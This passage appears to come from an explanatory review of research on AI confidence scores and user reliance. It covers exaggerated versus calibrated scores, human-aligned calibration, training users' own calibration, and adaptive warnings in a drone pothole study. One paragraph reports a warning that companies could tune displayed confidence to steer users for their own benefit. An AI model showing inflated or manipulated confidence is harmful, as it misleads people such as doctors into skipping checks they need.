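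This reply is reasonable if all that matters is the number of right answers. But people also use confidence scores to decide whether to look for more information. Suppose a doctor orders another test whenever the chance of a wrong diagnosis is above 25%. If the AI's true confidence is 70% but the screen shows 80%, the doctor will see a 20% chance of error instead of 30% and skip the test. Exaggerating confidence can therefore help people choose between two answers while making them worse at deciding whether to look for more information.

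Designers could try to get the benefit without the false number by displaying the true 70% next to a message such as "people who disagree with this system at 70% are usually wrong", if they had measured this. Li and colleagues also warn that companies could adjust the displayed confidence to influence users for the companies' benefit. Users would find it hard to tell such an adjustment from one intended to help them.

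### Correcting the scores before users see them

Li and colleagues regard calibrated scores as the fundamental solution. Their best evidence is the comparison between AIs within each experiment, because they randomly assigned people to them. Users of the well-calibrated AI gained 4.5 to 5.6 points more than users of the miscalibrated ones, and all four differences were significant. Telling people about the miscalibration produced no significant gain.

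The photo task had no group that saw answers without scores, so it doesn't show that calibrated scores are better than none. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison in 2020 and found no improvement in accuracy. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) also compared AI advice with and without calibrated scores, in the first of its three experiments, where 94 people predicted incomes. The scores reduced over-reliance, increased under-reliance and made no significant difference to accuracy, much like the aids in the photo task.

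A calibrated score can also mislead a user who knows something the AI doesn't. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of the answers it marks 70%. Among these, it is right 85% of the time when the user is unsure and 55% of the time when the user feels sure. If the user is right 65% of the time when they feel sure, they should keep their own answer in those cases, but they would switch if they compared their 65% with the displayed 70%.

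In 2023, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proposed a remedy for this problem called human-aligned calibration. In its simplest form, a designer calibrates the AI's scores separately for each level of the user's own confidence. In the example, an unsure user would see 85% and a sure user 55%, and both could safely follow the higher number. Unlike exaggeration, this makes the scores more accurate for the person reading them. But users must report how sure they are before they see a score, and the designer needs enough data to calibrate the AI for every combination of user and AI confidence.

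### Calibrating the user's own confidence

Users can also misuse a well-calibrated AI because they misjudge their own ability. Ma and colleagues tested three ways to correct this in their second experiment, in which 241 people predicted incomes without AI. One group had to think of reasons why each answer might be wrong, another could bet on their answers, a third practised with feedback on their own calibration, and a control group had no help. All three methods improved accuracy, but only thinking of reasons and practising with feedback significantly reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of people's confidence. The control group had the worst-calibrated confidence, yet rated it as more appropriate than those two groups rated theirs.

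With the feedback method, people learned after each case whether they had been right and whether their confidence matched the result. After 20 cases, they saw a chart of their accuracy at each level of confidence. The chart showed their own calibration rather than the AI's, but its success in combination with the feedback suggests that lay people might be able to use a similar chart for an AI.

Ma and colleagues chose this method for their third experiment, in which 117 people made 20 predictions with a well-calibrated AI that was right 75% of the time. About half had done the feedback session first. When these people disagreed with the AI, they chose the answer with the higher confidence, their own or the AI's, more often than the control group did. They also under-relied on the AI less and gave more accurate final answers, but they over-relied on it about as much as the control group.

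Much of this improvement may have come from practice. People in the feedback group had seen the right answers to 20 extra cases, while those in the control group had seen only a few demonstrations. The feedback group was already right 78% of the time before seeing the AI's advice, and the advice didn't significantly improve their accuracy. The measure of under-reliance also counts every wrong final answer when the AI was right, so it falls automatically if people start out more accurate. Ma and colleagues also used a stricter measure, accuracy in cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, and found no significant difference. A control group with the same practice but no feedback about confidence would separate the effect of practice from that of feedback.

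The method is also risky with a miscalibrated AI. When the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, people in the feedback group made more errors than the control group, as would be expected if they followed whichever answer had the higher confidence. This happened in seven of the 20 cases even though the AI was well calibrated. An overconfident AI would make more high-confidence errors, so Ma and colleagues advise designers to check the AI's calibration before trying to improve the user's.

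### Warning users when their reliance looks wrong

A designer can also wait until someone seems to be relying on the AI too much and then interrupt. Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested this in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants chose between the drone's automatic inspection and checking the road image themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather, and a gauge on the screen always showed its current reliability. People who checked the images themselves were right more than 80% of the time in either weather.

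The system treated choosing automatic inspection in bad weather as a sign of over-reliance. If a participant made this choice again within the next two checkpoints, the system gave a warning. Depending on the group, the warning was a red warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group received no warning.

| Group | Manual checks, good weather | Manual checks, bad weather | Accuracy, bad weather |
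|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

People without a warning hardly changed their behaviour, even though they had the gauge and heard a thunderstorm. The written message had the largest effect and also helped people tell roads with potholes from roads without them. The other warnings increased manual checks to between 37% and 42%. Differences in accuracy among the five groups were not significant overall (p = 0.18), perhaps because the groups were small. Okamura and Yamada analysed only 116 of the 194 participants because the rest didn't inspect enough checkpoints in time.

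The gauge gave users accurate information, and a prompt led them to act on it. Miscalibration is a harder problem because the number on the screen is wrong. To warn users at the right moments, the system must detect when they are more accurate than the AI. Okamura and Yamada could set the drone's reliability themselves, but a system that relied on overconfident scores would miss many of the cases where a warning was needed. Designers who knew the AI's true accuracy well enough to fix this could also correct the scores. Warnings are therefore most useful when the scores are right but users don't act on them.
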